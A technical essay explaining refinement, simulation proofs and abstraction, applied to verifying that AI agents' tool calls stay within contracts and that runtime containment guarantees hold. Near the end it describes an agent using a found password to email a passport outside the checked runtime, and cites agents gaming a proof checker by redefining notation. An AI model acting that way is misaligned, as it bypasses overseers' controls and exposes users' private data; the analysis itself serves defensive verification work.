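The real service puts the message in a queue and contacts Ana's mail server later. If her mailbox is full at that moment, the message bounces. For a single message, the two transition systems look like this:

```
model      new  --send-->  will-deliver  --delivered-->  done
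           new  --send-->  will-bounce   --bounced---->  failed

service    idle --send-->  queued        --delivered-->  done
                           queued        --bounced---->  failed
```

Both have the same traces. A send is followed by a delivery or a bounce, or by nothing yet. The service therefore refines the model, but no forward simulation can prove it:

1. The start condition forces R(idle, new), because the model has no other start state.
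2. The service can take the step from idle to queued. The model has to match the send from new, and its two send steps lead to will-deliver and will-bounce. So R must relate queued to at least one of these.
3. Suppose R(queued, will-deliver) holds. The service can now bounce the message, but the model has no bounce from will-deliver.
4. Suppose R(queued, will-bounce) holds. The service can deliver the message, and the model has no delivery from will-bounce.

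Relating queued to both states doesn't help, because the step condition has to hold for every related pair. Every refinement mapping is a forward simulation, so no abstraction function exists either.

The problem is also practical. When the service replies "queued", a runtime that keeps its records in the contract's terms has to record an outcome. Whichever outcome it records may turn out to be false, and the agent may act on it before the real outcome is known.

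### Backward simulation and prophecy variables

The trouble is one of timing, since the model fixes the outcome before the service does. A *backward simulation* gets around this by working from the end of a run towards its beginning:

```
total:  every system state c has at least one a with R(c, a)

start:  if c is a start state, every a with R(c, a) is a start state

step:   whenever the system has a step from c to c′ and R(c′, a′) holds,
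        there is some a with R(c, a) from which the model can get to a′,
        showing the same visible action (or none)
```

For the email, let R relate idle to new, queued to both will-deliver and will-bounce, done to done, and failed to failed. The send step ends in queued, so each of the two abstract states related to queued needs a predecessor, and new is a predecessor of both. A delivery ends in done, which the model reaches from will-deliver, and R relates queued to will-deliver. A bounce works the same way through will-bounce. So R is a backward simulation, even though it failed as a forward one.

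This proves refinement because we can build a matching abstract run backward from the end of any finite run. We pick any abstract state related to the last state, then use the step condition to find an abstract state for each earlier state in turn. At the beginning, the start condition guarantees that the abstract state is a start state. In effect, we choose between will-deliver and will-bounce after learning what happened.

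Backward simulations can fail for infinite runs, because the argument starts from the last state and an infinite run has none. Suppose the service sends a visible "still trying" notice after each failed attempt and may retry forever. In the model, the call fixes a finite number of failed attempts in advance. If R relates queued to every possible number, all the conditions hold, and each finite series of notices has a match in the model. The service can also produce an endless series, which the model can't match. Lynch and Vaandrager exclude such cases by requiring that each system state be related to only finitely many abstract states. With a fixed limit of, say, ten attempts, the argument also holds for infinite runs.

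*Prophecy variables* achieve the same thing while keeping the proof in the forward direction. Abadi and Lamport introduced them, following a suggestion by Jim Saxe. For the proof only, we add to the service a variable p that holds a guess about the outcome:

```
send:        sets p to "delivered" or "bounced", arbitrarily
delivered:   possible only if p = "delivered"
bounced:     possible only if p = "bounced"
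```

The state queued is now two states, and a refinement mapping exists. It maps queued with p = "delivered" to will-deliver, and queued with p = "bounced" to will-bounce. For a queue of several messages, p holds one guess per message. Lamport and Merz do the same in an example with a set of inputs that the system may either process or throw away.

Adding p does not change the visible behaviour, as required. Every run of the original service has a counterpart in which the guess is right. If the guess is wrong, the service with p gets stuck in the queued state. This looks strange but is harmless, because the original service also has runs in which nothing further happens. If we also require that every queued message eventually gets an outcome, runs with a wrong guess are excluded. Lamport and Merz stress that such a specification is for verifying a system, not for describing one.

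The same problem arises in real protocols. *Correctness of At-Most-Once Message Delivery Protocols* (Lampson, Lynch and Søgaard-Andersen, 1993) verifies two protocols that deliver messages in order and without duplicates, one of them the handshake that TCP and other transport protocols use. The specification allows messages to get lost only between a crash and the end of the recovery. A forward simulation can fail if an implementation decides which messages are lost at a later point than the specification does. The paper therefore adds a "delayed-decision specification" between the original specification and the protocols. A backward simulation links the two specifications, and the proofs from thenew specification down to the protocols use forward simulations, which are more intuitive.

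A simpler option is to add "pending" to the tool contract as an outcome and let a later step replace it with "delivered" or "bounced". The queued state then corresponds to "pending", so an ordinary abstraction function exists, and the runtime has a true outcome to record. The runtime can achieve the same result without a change to the contract by storing the set of outcomes that are still possible, {will-deliver, will-bounce}, and narrowing it when a notice arrives. Lynch and Vaandrager call a correspondence between system states and sets of abstract states a *forward-backward simulation*.

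The contract with the early outcome is correct only as long as nobody can observe the queue. If the service offers a status tool that replies "queued", the model has no trace containing that reply, so refinement fails regardless of which simulation is chosen.

### History variables

A service can also store too little to define an abstraction function. Suppose `sent` is the list of all messages ever sent, and a second tool, `count_sent`, returns its length. The service discards its log and keeps only a counter. An agent can't detect this, because both tools still behave as their contracts require.

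But no abstraction function can map the counter to the list. After one message, the counter is 1 whatever the message was, so the function would have to map 1 both to the list containing only "Hi Ana" and to the list containing only "Hi Ben". A relation can pair 1 with both lists. If R holds whenever the length of `sent` equals the counter, it is a forward simulation, because each new message adds one to both the length and the counter.

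To get a refinement mapping instead, we add a *history variable* h, which starts as the empty list and grows by one message with each send. It has no influence on the service. The mapping then reads `sent` from h. Lamport and Merz use this for the system that outputs averages. One version stores every number it has received, and the other stores only the sum and the count. After the inputs 3 and −2, both versions have output 3 and then ½. We can compute the sum and the count from the full sequence, so mapping the first version to the second is easy. To map the second to the first, we have to add a history variable to the second that records the sequence.

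Lynch and Vaandrager prove the general result that a forward simulation exists exactly when one can find a refinement mapping after adding a history variable, and a backward simulation exists exactly when one can do so after adding a prophecy variable. The agent's budget also fits this pattern, with the past cost estimates as the history variable.

An agent's runtime often stores a log of its own calls, which resembles h. In a proof, h is correct by definition because it changes with every send step, whoever causes it. But a runtime's log includes only the calls that pass through the runtime, so it omits an email that a colleague sends from the same account.

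Like prophecy variables, history variables can't make an incorrect service correct. If the contracts include a tool `list_sent` that returns all messages, the service that discards its log can't implement it. We can still add h to the proof, but `list_sent` can't read it.

### When a simulation exists

*Data Refinement Refined* (He, Hoare and Sanders, 1986) shows that refinement between data types can always be proved by simulation, a property called completeness. A concrete type refines an abstract one if every program that initialises the type, applies its operations and reads off a final result gives only results with the concrete operations that it could also give with the abstract ones. The paper uses "downwards" and "upwards" simulations, which correspond to forward and backward simulations. Either is sufficient to prove refinement. Whenever refinement holds, there is an intermediate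 type, with a downwards simulation connecting it to the concrete type and an upwards simulation connecting it to the abstract one.

The result requires every operation to have at least one outcome in every state, so a tool that may hang needs an explicit outcome for that case. It also requires the upwards simulation to be finitary, which is the finiteness condition that the endless "still trying" notices violate.

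Lynch and Vaandrager prove the corresponding theorem for traces, using an intermediate system whose state is the list of visible actions so far. For the email, one such state is "sent, nothing reported yet", which is much like the pending outcome. The system has a forward simulation to the intermediate system because the visible actions so far determine the intermediate system's state. The intermediate system has a backward simulation to the model because each of its states can be reached in only one way. The theorem needs no side condition for finite traces, but for infinite traces the model must have *finite invisible nondeterminism*, meaning that it has finitely many start states and that any finite series of visible actions leaves only finitely many states it could be in.

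The same paper classifies the methods by strength. Every refinement mapping is both a forward and a backward simulation, and every forward or backward simulation yields a forward-backward simulation.

| Method | What each system step from c to c′ requires | Sure to exist for a correct system if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refinement mapping | The one abstract state of c leads to the one abstract state of c′ | The model is deterministic, and each system state has only one run leading to it |
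| Forward simulation | Every a related to c leads to some a′ related to c′ | The model is deterministic |
| Backward simulation | Every a′ related to c′ comes from some a related to c | Each system state has only one run leading to it |
| Forward-backward simulation | For every set related to c, some set related to c′ has all its members reachable from that set | No condition |

The last column is about finite traces. "Deterministic" means that the model has one start state and that the visible actions so far leave at most one possible abstract state. The second row is useful for writing tool contracts. If the calls and replies always determine the next abstract state, a correct tool has a forward simulation. The early-outcome email contract doesn't meet this condition, because the same call and reply can lead to either will-deliver or will-bounce. The contract meets it when it uses the pending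 outcome instead.

Abadi and Lamport's theorem is about refinement mappings and includes requirements of eventual progress, such as "every queued message eventually gets an outcome". If the system refines the model, one can add a history variable and then a prophecy variable to the system so that a refinement mapping exists, provided that three conditions hold:

- The system's specification is *machine closed*. Its progress requirement doesn't exclude any finite run that its steps allow.
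- The model has finite invisible nondeterminism.
- The model is *internally continuous*. If it forbids a complete run whose visible part it allows, then some finite part of the run is enough to show this.

The last condition is the least intuitive. In a mail model where the call fixes only whether the attempts will ever end, the nondeterminism is finite because there are just two possibilities. But any finite number of "still trying" notices is consistent with "the attempts will end", so only the whole infinite run can refute it. Abadi and Lamport use a similar example, a counter that may or may not stop, to show that their prophecy variables can't handle such a model.

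Given a sufficiently expressive language, Lamport and Merz later do without all three conditions by using history variables, added stuttering steps, and a constant that predicts something about the entire run. They describe this general construction as "a state-based veneer over a behavioral proof", since it brings back the reasoning about whole runs that refinement mappings are supposed to avoid. Completeness theorems guarantee that a proof exists, but finding it may still be hard. Lamport and Merz report that they never managed to define the prophecy variables of the 1991 theorem for a realistic example. Their newer kind of prophecy variable, used above for the email, was practical enough to verify a simplified algorithm that takes consistent snapshots of shared memory while other processes write to it.

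### seL4

Simulation proofs work for real software. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) verified a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with full access to the hardware. It consists of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler. The proof relates three levels. The top level is an abstract specification of what each system call does. The middle level is an executable specification, which fixes the data structures and algorithms and which a tool translated from a prototype written in Haskell. The bottom level is the C code. A machine-checked proof by forward simulation connects each level to the next, and since refinement is transitive, the C code refines the abstract specification.

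In the abstract specification, the scheduler may pick any runnable thread or the idle thread, while the executable specification searches queues in order of priority. Here the implementation makes its choice in the same step as the specification, so the queued-email problem doesn't arise. The transition systems also include the programs that run on the kernel. Their steps may change any memory they can access, in any way, so the theorem covers malicious programs too.

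Most of the work went into proving invariants, such as that every reference in the kernel points to an object of the right type. In the proof relating the two specifications, the simulation itself took at most 20% of the effort. Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct, and they left out the code that starts the kernel. According to Trustworthy Systems' *The L4.verified project*, the chain of refinements later extended down to the compiled binary, which removes the need to trust the compiler.

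## Which conclusions transfer from the model to the system

A refinement proof like seL4's is useful because people can then prove something about the model and conclude it about the system. The argument has three premises:

```
1.  Claim P is true of the model.
2.  The system refines the model.
3.  Refinement preserves claims of P's kind.

So the translation of P is true of the system.
```

The third premise is the easiest to overlook. It is true for "Ana never gets two copies of the message", but not for "the agent can always try again" or "ticket numbers reveal nothing about the customer".

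Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, carry out the whole argument for PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. The framework receives actions from a language model and turns them into events with effects outside, or into events without any effect if it rejects the action. In the proof, a procedure with no body stands in for the language model. It may return any value of the action type, so the result does not depend on how the language model behaves. The theorem assumes that:

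- every step of the abstract model obeys an abstract policy, whatever actions come in;
- a forward simulation matches every step of the framework with a step of the abstract model;
- whenever two steps match and the abstract one obeys the abstract policy, the framework's step obeys a concrete policy.

Every step of the framework therefore obeys the concrete policy. Dafny, a program verifier, checks the proof, which builds a matching abstract run step by step, as in the previous section. To extend the result to the deployed system, Moon and Varshney have to assume that every externally visible effect has a corresponding event in the model. This assumption, which they call *effect exclusivity*, is part of the trusted base, meaning everything a proof assumes without proving.

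With an abstraction function, a policy P about the model translates into a policy about the system that is true of a system state c exactly when P is true of α(c). In the soft-delete example, 2 ∉ live translates to "no row with id 2 has a null in `deleted_at`", which doesn't imply that the message's text is gone. With an abstraction relation, we can conclude only that P is true of at least one valid description of c. This is why the recorded bound in the budget example lets us draw conclusions about the most that the agent has spent, but not about the least.

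### "Never" and "can"

Model checkers are programs that search all the states of a finite system to see whether a claim holds. Many systems have too many states for this. In *Model Checking and Abstraction* (Clarke, Grumberg and Long, 1994), one example is a circuit with more than 10^1300 reachable states. The paper's solution is to group states with a function h, which has the same role as α, and to search a smaller model:

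```
the model can start in a       if some c with h(c) = a is a start state

the model can go from a to a′  if some c with h(c) = a can go to
                               some c′ with h(c′) = a′
```

This is called *existential abstraction*, after the word "some". Applying h to each state in a run of the system gives a run of the model, so the model is an over-approximation. The model usually also has runs that match no run of the system, because the system may enter the group a at one state and leave it only from another, while the model lets the second step follow the first.

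Claims about all runs transfer from the model to the system because every run of the system is also a run of the model. For example, if the model never reaches a bad state, neither does the system. Clarke and colleagues prove this for every formula of a temporal logic that can express "on all paths" but not "on some path". When such a formula is false of the model, it may still be true of the system, because the run that violates it may exist only in the model.

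In this example, a "never" claim transfers and a "can" claim does not. A mail service blocks an address after a bounce and silently drops every later message to it. An agent may call the tool `retry_email` as long as Ana has no copy of the message. The contract's abstract state is the number of copies Ana has, and a retry may succeed or fail.

```
system   open      --retry-->  delivered
         open      --retry-->  blocked      (the message bounces)
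         blocked   --retry-->  blocked      (the service drops it)

h        open, blocked  →  0 copies
         delivered      →  1 copy

model    0 copies  --retry-->  1 copy
         0 copies  --retry-->  0 copies
```

The service starts in the state "open".

| Claim | Model | System |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana never gets two copies | True | True |
| After any number of failures, another retry can succeed | True | False once the address is blocked |

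In the model, there is always a step from 0 copies to 1 copy. In the system, only "open" has such a step, but h puts "open" and "blocked" in the same group. An agent that relies on the second claim may keep retrying forever. If Ana's address is blocked from the start, the system never delivers a copy, but this true claim can't be proved from the model because the model allows a delivery. This kind of false alarm wastes effort but doesn't lead to a false conclusion.

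"Can" claims need an under-approximation, a model that contains only steps the system can match. We keep a step from a to a′ only if *every* state c in the group a can go to some state in the group a′. In the example, this removes the step from 0 copies to 1 copy, so we can no longer prove the false claim. If we then add a `blocked` flag to the abstract state, the step returns for addresses that are not blocked, and we can prove that a retry to those addresses can succeed.

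Some claims need both kinds of model at once. The lecture slides *Model Checking, Abstractions and Reductions* (2022) give the example that in every state of every run, there is some way to reach a reset state. "An agent can always undo its last deletion" has the same form. Such claims can be checked on a model that marks each step as one the system *may* take or one it *must* be able to take, using the may-steps for the "every run" part and the must-steps for the "some way" part. *The Existence of Finite Abstractions for Branching Time Model Checking* (2004) shows that the frameworks of its time were incomplete for "can" claims and mixed claims. It fixes this by letting an abstract state split into several more precise ones, much as the `blocked` flag splits "0 copies".

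Clarke and colleagues also give a condition under which all claims transfer in both directions, but in their experience it allows very little simplification. They warn that absence of deadlock does not transfer either, because it means that some next step always exists, which is a "can" claim. They recommend proving a stronger claim about progress, and in a footnote one of the three prefers systems that "will do something useful to those that might".

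Even when a "can" claim is true, the agent may not be able to bring about the outcome. In the state "open", for example, the retry can succeed, but Ana's mail server decides whether the message bounces.

### Plans that work in the model

An agent that plans with tool contracts relies on "can" claims all the time, because it assumes that a plan that works in the model also works in the system. Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2024), in *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories*, give conditions for this, in a revised version of work from 2017. They describe an agent at two levels. Each level has axioms about the initial state, about when each action is possible, and about what it changes. A mapping implements each high-level action as a low-level program and defines each high-level fact by a low-level formula. Their example is a delivery to a café:

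```
deliver(s)     is   unload(s), then getSignature(s)
Delivered(s)   is   Unloaded(s) and Signed(s)
Priority(s)    is   BadWeather or Express(s)
```

They call this a refinement mapping, but it starts from the model, unlike Abadi and Lamport's refinement mapping. The formulas for facts still amount to an abstraction function, because the low-level state determines whether Delivered(s) is true.

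The high level is a *sound abstraction* if every case that the low-level axioms allow has a counterpart that the high-level axioms allow. The case and its counterpart must agree on all high-level facts, both at the start and after any sequence of high-level actions. A high-level action must also be possible if and only if its low-level program can run to completion. Because this condition holds in both directions, the definition is stronger than over-approximation, which people in model checking also call sound.

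With a sound abstraction, plans transfer. If the high-level axioms imply that a sequence of actions is possible and achieves a goal, the low-level axioms imply that some way of carrying it out achieves the translated goal. In the example, the plan "take route A, take route C, deliver" becomes four stretches of road, an unloading and a signature. Route B goes through a location that is closed to express shipments and closed in bad weather, so the high-level axioms forbid it for priority shipments. Without that precondition, the high-level axioms would imply that a plan with route B works for an express shipment, but no sequence of roads could implement it. The blocked email address caused the same problem.

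The theorem has some limits that matter for tools:

- The plan has to follow from the high-level axioms, and being consistent with them is not enough. In the example, they leave open whether the shipment has priority, so route B looks possible, although the low-level axioms rule it out. A *complete abstraction* excludes this by requiring every case that the high level allows to have a low-level counterpart.
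- The way to carry out the plan may differ from case to case. If an agent doesn't know which of two roads is closed, each case may have a route that works, without any one route that works in both.
- The two levels are compared only after complete high-level actions. According to the high-level plan, the shipment is only ever at the warehouse, a junction or the café, but on the road it also passes through two other places. A "never" claim about its location could be false halfway through an action.
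- All ways of carrying out an action must have the same effect on the high-level facts. This excludes `retry_email`, which can succeed or fail. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2023) extends the definition to actions with several possible outcomes.

Language models can help write the high-level description. Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, had GPT-4o write abstract planning problems from detailed ones. It generally succeeded in simple settings, though it abstracted actions better than the facts they change. The researchers did not ask it for a mapping between the detailed and abstract problems, and the definition of soundness doesn't apply without one.

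### "Eventually"

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) summarises the standard distinction between safety and liveness. If a run violates a safety property, such as "Ana never gets two copies", the violation shows up after finitely many steps and nothing later can repair it. A liveness property, such as "every message eventually gets an outcome", can still be satisfied after any finite beginning of a run, since a message may still arrive however long it has been in the queue.

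A forward simulation alone doesn't establish that a mail service will eventually deliver or bounce a pending message, because the simulation can hold even if the service takes hidden steps forever. For example, two of the service's processes could keep handing the message back and forth while it stays "pending".

The model determines which premise is false. If the model may stop at "pending", the claim was never true of it. If we add the requirement that a pending message must eventually get an outcome, the claim is true of the model, but the system no longer refines the model. The simulation doesn't reveal this because it checks only single steps. Clarkson and Schneider can say that refinement never invalidates a property of single runs, including liveness, because their refinement covers complete infinite runs and they treat a run that stops as one that repeats its last state forever.

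Existential abstraction avoids the false conclusion differently. It turns the handover into a step from "pending" to "pending", which can repeat forever in the model, so the "eventually" property is false there. But if h leaves out the number of attempts, a correct service that gives up after ten attempts produces the same loop, and checking the model gives a false alarm.

To prove that the loop ends, one can look for a quantity that decreases with every hidden step and can't decrease forever, such as the number of attempts left. The proof may also need a fairness assumption, such as that a process that is repeatedly ready to run eventually runs. An agent's developer can rarely check this for someone else's mail service. A deadline is often more practical. "Within an hour, the runtime records the message as delivered, bounced or unknown" is a safety property, since after an hour we can tell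 whether it was violated. The runtime can enforce it with its own clock, whatever the mail service does.

### Confidentiality and the refinement paradox

Suppose a help desk has a tool, `open_ticket`, whose contract allows it to return any six-digit number. Ticket numbers appear in email subject lines, where many people see them. This is harmless if the tool picks the number without regard to the customer. Now suppose a developer writes a version that returns the customer's six-digit account number. Every reply satisfies the contract and the simulation proof still succeeds, but every subject line now reveals an account number.

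This is the *refinement paradox*. Morgan gives its shortest form in *The Shadow Knows*. If v is a visible variable and h a hidden one, ordinary refinement lets a programmer replace "choose v from T" with "set v to h", as long as h is in T. According to Guttman's *Information Flow, Distributed Systems, and Refinement, by Example*, Morgan credits the observation to J. Jacob, who did not use the name.

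The error is in premise 3. Refinement preserves claims that we can check one run at a time, and a leak isn't visible in a single run. If a customer with account number 482913 gets ticket 482913, this could be a coincidence. To find out, we have to check whether the same customer could have received a different number in another run. Clarkson and Schneider call a property of a whole set of runs a *hyperproperty*. Their main example is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982. It requires that if we delete all the commands of users with access to secrets from a run, the other users still observe the same things. A run is therefore acceptable only if a certain other run also exists, and refinement may remove that other run.

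"Can" claims fail to transfer for the same reason, since they require a successful run to exist. Some claims about performance also fail to transfer. Suppose a contract allows both fast and slow replies, and the mean response time over all its runs is under a second. An implementation that has only the slow runs still refines the contract, but its mean response time can be over a second.

Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement preserves exactly the *subset-closed* hyperproperties. A hyperproperty is subset-closed if, whenever a set of runs has it, every subset has it too. For other hyperproperties, *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (2019) points out that the system must have the same set of behaviours as the model, not just a subset of them.

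Some confidentiality properties are subset-closed, such as *observational determinism*, which requires that two runs that look the same to an observer at the start also look the same afterwards. For example, `open_ticket` could be required to return the next number in a public sequence. No implementation of that contract can leak the account number through the ticket, because the contract fully determines what the observer sees. Guttman credits this remedy to A. W. Roscoe and colleagues. Observational determinism can also be used to test a contract before anyone writes the tool. "Any six-digit number" fails the test, so that contract won't protect the account number.

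Morgan keeps the free choice and restricts refinement instead. Each hidden variable gets a "shadow", the set of values it could still have, given everything the observer has seen. If all million account numbers were possible before an arbitrary choice of ticket number, they are all still possible afterwards. Replacing that choice with "set v to h" would leave only one, so Morgan's version of refinement forbids it. The observer also remembers earlier values, so a program that copies h into v and then overwrites v with zero still leaks h. In the same way, a tool that corrects the ticket number after sending the first email has already leaked the account number. *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II* (Kammüller, 2024) generalises Morgan's solution from sequential programs to infrastructures with several actors.

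### What an abstraction forgets

Suppose an agent has a tool that frees disk space:

```
clean_up()
  postcondition   files′ = files,   sent′ = sent
```

The abstraction function reads `files` from the user's folders. Backups are stored elsewhere on the disk and aren't in the model. One version of the tool empties a cache, and another deletes every backup. Both leave the abstract state unchanged, so both satisfy the contract, and a simulation proof works for either.

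No theorem about the model can exclude the second version. Both versions refine the same model, so a conclusion transfers only if it is true of both. "The backups survive" is true of only one, so it does not transfer. A better proof would not change this, because the abstraction function maps the disk with backups and the disk without them to the same abstract state, so every translated claim has the same truth value for both.

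Even a complete abstraction can lose information in this way. *A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction* (2024) uses "forgetting" to mean removing the low-level vocabulary from a set of axioms while keeping what they imply in the high-level vocabulary. A sound abstraction is complete exactly when its high-level account of the initial state is the result of such forgetting, so a complete abstraction contains nothing about backups unless some high-level fact depends on them.

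Adding `backups` to the abstract state, with the clause backups′ = backups, makes the destructive version violate the contract, but it doesn't protect other state that the contract omits, such as file permissions or version histories. A broader clause could forbid the tool from changing anything outside a given list of folders. However, many tools also write logs and temporary files, so the folders that hold them must be on the list for the clause to be true, and the clause doesn't protect anything in a listed folder.

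In Moon and Varshney's theorem, the concrete policy can include a rule that the framework must never delete a backup. The proof would then fail for the destructive tool, because the abstract policy doesn't imply the rule. But someone has to think of the rule first, and the deletion has to appear among the modelled events. If `clean_up` starts a shell script that deletes the backups without producing an event, effect exclusivity is false and the theorem doesn't cover the deletion.

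### Vacuous truth

All three premises can also be true of a claim that has almost no content. Suppose the abstract state includes a list `exports`, and the claim is that every entry in `exports` has a manager's approval. No tool contract adds anything to `exports`. When an agent emails a customer file to someone outside the company, the contract for `send_email` adds the message to `sent` instead. The claim is true of every run of the model because `exports` is always empty, and a statement about all members of an empty list is *vacuously true*. If `exports` stands for a database table that no program writes to, the translated claim is also true of the system, even though the agent can send the file to anyone.

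The same thing happens with conditions that never occur. "Whenever a manager withdraws approval, the agent stops" is vacuously true if the model has no step in which a manager withdraws approval.

A claim can also have some content but be too weak. Clarke and colleagues verified a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers. Their first specification required it either to return the right product or to signal an overflow, so a circuit that always signals an overflow would have passed. They noticed this and added two requirements. If the factors have at most 16 binary digits between them, the circuit must not signal an overflow, and if they have 18 or more, it must. (With 17 digits, either may be correct.)

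Ciliberto and colleagues point out that enforcing a contract cannot correct its content if that content is wrong. Moon and Varshney use language models to write their specifications and include automatic checks meant to reject vacuous ones.

One simple check is whether the situation a claim is about can arise. *Model Checking, Abstractions and Reductions* pairs the claim that every request eventually gets a grant with a "sanity check" that a request can occur. The sanity check is itself a "can" claim, so passing it on an over-approximating model isn't enough, because the model may contain a request that the system never makes. For `exports`, it would be better to run the real tools in a test environment, email a customer file to an outside address, and see whether an entry appears in the list.

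## From system state to the world: fidelity and adequacy

Emailing a real file and then looking in the real `exports` table involves things that no proof can contain, such as a disk, a mail server or a person with an inbox. A simulation relates two mathematical objects, so it can only include descriptions of these things. The "system state" in the soft-delete example was a list of rows on paper, and the lowest level of the 2009 seL4 proof was a formal account of C code.

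To conclude anything about real email, we therefore need conditions under which a formal description remains true of what it describes. Ciliberto and colleagues state these conditions most fully for agent tools. Their runtime requires a proof before each call that the call respects an agreed contract.

### Worlds and contract states

A *world*, w, is a configuration of everything the contract concerns at a given moment, and a *contract state*, s, is what the tools would report about that world at that moment. For an agent that manages investments, w includes the emails that recipients have received, the posts that the public can read, and the cash and pending orders at the broker. The contract state includes only the parts that the contract needs.

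An abstract state, as defined at the beginning, is a true description of the system, but a contract state may be false because a tool can report something false. Someone therefore has to establish separately that the contract state is true. The recorded state is the runtime's latest reading of s.

The relation ρ(w, s) holds when s is a valid description of w. It is an abstraction relation like R, with the world in the place of the system state. In the paper's main example, a travel agency's agent may send a family's passport only to the consulate. Let `sent` be a log of pairs (document, recipient), and let `disclosed` be the set of pairs in which the recipient really has received some of the document. A simple version of the contract is then:

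```
ρ(w, s):    disclosed(w) ⊆ sent(s)      the log omits no disclosure
C(s):       sent(s) ⊆ Allowed           the contract permits every log entry
Safe(w):    disclosed(w) ⊆ Allowed      the contract permits every disclosure
```

The runtime enforces the clause C, and Safe is what the family wants. The log must include every email that arrived, though it may also include some that never did.

### Transition models and admissible calls

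Each tool T has a *transition model* D_T(i, s, s′), which relates an input i and a starting state s to every state s′ that the call may pass through. A postcondition covers only the end of a call that finishes. A transition model also covers the states in between, the effects of a call that hangs, and outside changes during the call, such as new mail. For sending document d to recipient r, the model is:

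```
D_send((d, r), s, s′):    sent(s) ⊆ sent(s′) ⊆ sent(s) ∪ {(d, r)}
```

A call is *admissible* in s if the model allows at least one resulting state s′ and every such s′ satisfies C. Without the requirement of at least one state, a call that the model does not cover would be admissible, since it has no modelled outcomes that could violate C. The same requirement lets us add a precondition to a call by removing all of the call's transitions from states where the precondition is false. A `send` call is admissible exactly when (d, r) ∈ Allowed.

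The contract may hide parts of the state from the agent, such as the contents of the passport, so the agent has to prove that the call is admissible in every compliant state that would look the same to it. The state may also change while the agent works on its proof. Between calls, the runtime performs *control steps*, in which it waits, corrects something or closes the contract, and these have a transition model too. A proof must cover every state that could arise within a chosen number of control steps. This accounts for changes between calls, such as the colleague's restored message in the soft-delete example.

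Requiring C to hold at every instant is stricter than the usual rule for invariants, which lets them be false in the middle of an operation. If a payment leaves one account before it reaches another, the clause has to allow for money in transit.

### The assumptions

The theorem about the world has six assumptions:

| Assumption | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Sound checking | If the checker accepts a proof of a statement, the statement is true |
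| Coverage | An operation reaches only states that its transition model allows |
| Initialisation and control | A control step activates the contract only in a state that satisfies C, and every later control step is admissible |
| Execution integrity | Operations follow each other without gaps, the runtime reads the state after each one, and it runs a call only after accepting a proof for that call |
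| Fidelity | A contract state that describes the world when an operation starts continues to describe it throughout |
| Adequacy | If a compliant state describes a world, that world is safe |

Let E_T contain the changes of state that can really happen during a call, and let Ê_T contain the joint changes of world and state. Then three of the assumptions are:

```
coverage:   enabled(i, s) and E_T(i, s, s′)    imply   D_T(i, s, s′)

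fidelity:   ρ(w, s) and enabled(i, s)
            and Ê_T(i, w, s, w′, s′)           imply   ρ(w′, s′)

adequacy:   ρ(w, s) and C(s)                   imply   Safe(w)
```

"Enabled" means the model allows at least one outcome. Coverage is the over-approximation condition from model checking. Coverage and fidelity together form the step condition of a forward simulation, with the real course of events in place of the concrete transition system.

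Fidelity constrains how a programmer writes the tool. If the routine sends the passport first and logs it afterwards, for a moment the consulate has a document that is missing from the log, so ρ is false. The routine therefore has to log first, as the payment ledger in the same paper does. If it crashes after logging but before sending the passport, the log contains a disclosure that never happened, but ρ still holds.

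Adequacy is easy to prove here, because disclosed(w) ⊆ sent(s) ⊆ Allowed. Choosing a Safe that captures what people want is harder. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match.

Execution integrity also requires the runtime itself to construct the statement that the agent has to prove. If the agent could supply the text, it could define a notation that turns the statement into "True" and then prove that. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which agents exploited a proof-submission system this way.

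### The proof of world safety

The theorem is that Safe is true of the world at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. "Operation" below means a tool call or a control step.

1. The runtime begins with an inactive contract and performs a control step. If this activates the contract, the new state satisfies C, by the control assumption and coverage. The state also describes the world, because fidelity includes a clause about activation. Nobody has to know anything about the world on the day of signing.
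2. Suppose that C(s) and ρ(w, s) hold when an operation starts. If it is a control step, it is admissible by assumption. If it is a call, the runtime has accepted a proof for exactly this call (execution integrity), so the statement is true (sound checking). That statement covers the actual state, because only control steps have happened since the agent's last view, and their models include whatever those steps did (coverage).
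3. Every state that the operation reaches is one that its model allows (coverage), and the model allows only states that satisfy C (admissibility). So C holds throughout.
4. The state continues to describe the world throughout (fidelity).
5. The next operation starts in the state where this one ended (execution integrity), so steps 2 to 4 apply again. By induction, C and ρ hold at every instant. If an operation never returns, steps 3 and 4 cover it for as long as it runs.
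6. At every instant, then, a compliant state describes the world, so the world is safe (adequacy).

In practice, the runtime takes a short time between operations to read the state and start the next routine. An appendix accounts for these gaps by adding a gap of bounded length to each operation and enlarging that operation's model to match.

The agent's own proofs enter only in step 2 and concern only contract states, while the world appears in steps 1, 4 and 6. The paper comes with a formalisation in Lean, a proof assistant, which can confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumptions but not that a particular mail service meets them. In a deployment, fidelity is a factual claim about other people's computers. The definition of C determines which steps a C program can take, but a mail service has no such definition, so Ê_T stands for whatever can happen.

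### An action outside the checked interface

Suppose the agent finds the password for the mail account in a configuration file. During a control step, it emails the passport to a stranger without going through the runtime. The new world w′ is unsafe. Let s′ be the contract state at that moment.

- If s′ does not describe w′, fidelity has failed. This happens if the log doesn't contain the email.
- If s′ describes w′ and satisfies C, adequacy has failed, because a compliant state describes an unsafe world. This happens if somebody has defined ρ so that only emails sent through the runtime count.
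- If s′ describes w′ and violates C, the log has gained a forbidden entry. Coverage has failed if the model of the control step does not allow that change. If the model does allow it, the control step was never admissible, which contradicts the control assumption.

If the action happens during a tool call instead of a control step, the last case would mean that the call cannot have a valid proof. These are the only cases, so no choice of ρ or transition model can make the theorem apply to a system with this back door.

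The argument is the contrapositive of the theorem, but it is useful for diagnosis because each kind of failure needs a different repair. When adequacy fails, someone has to rewrite the clause or the relation. A larger model can restore coverage but not fidelity, so when the log misses an email, someone has to take away the password or route all mail through the log. Finding the email in the provider's records an hour later does not restore the guarantee, because the guarantee covered every instant.

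### Isolation

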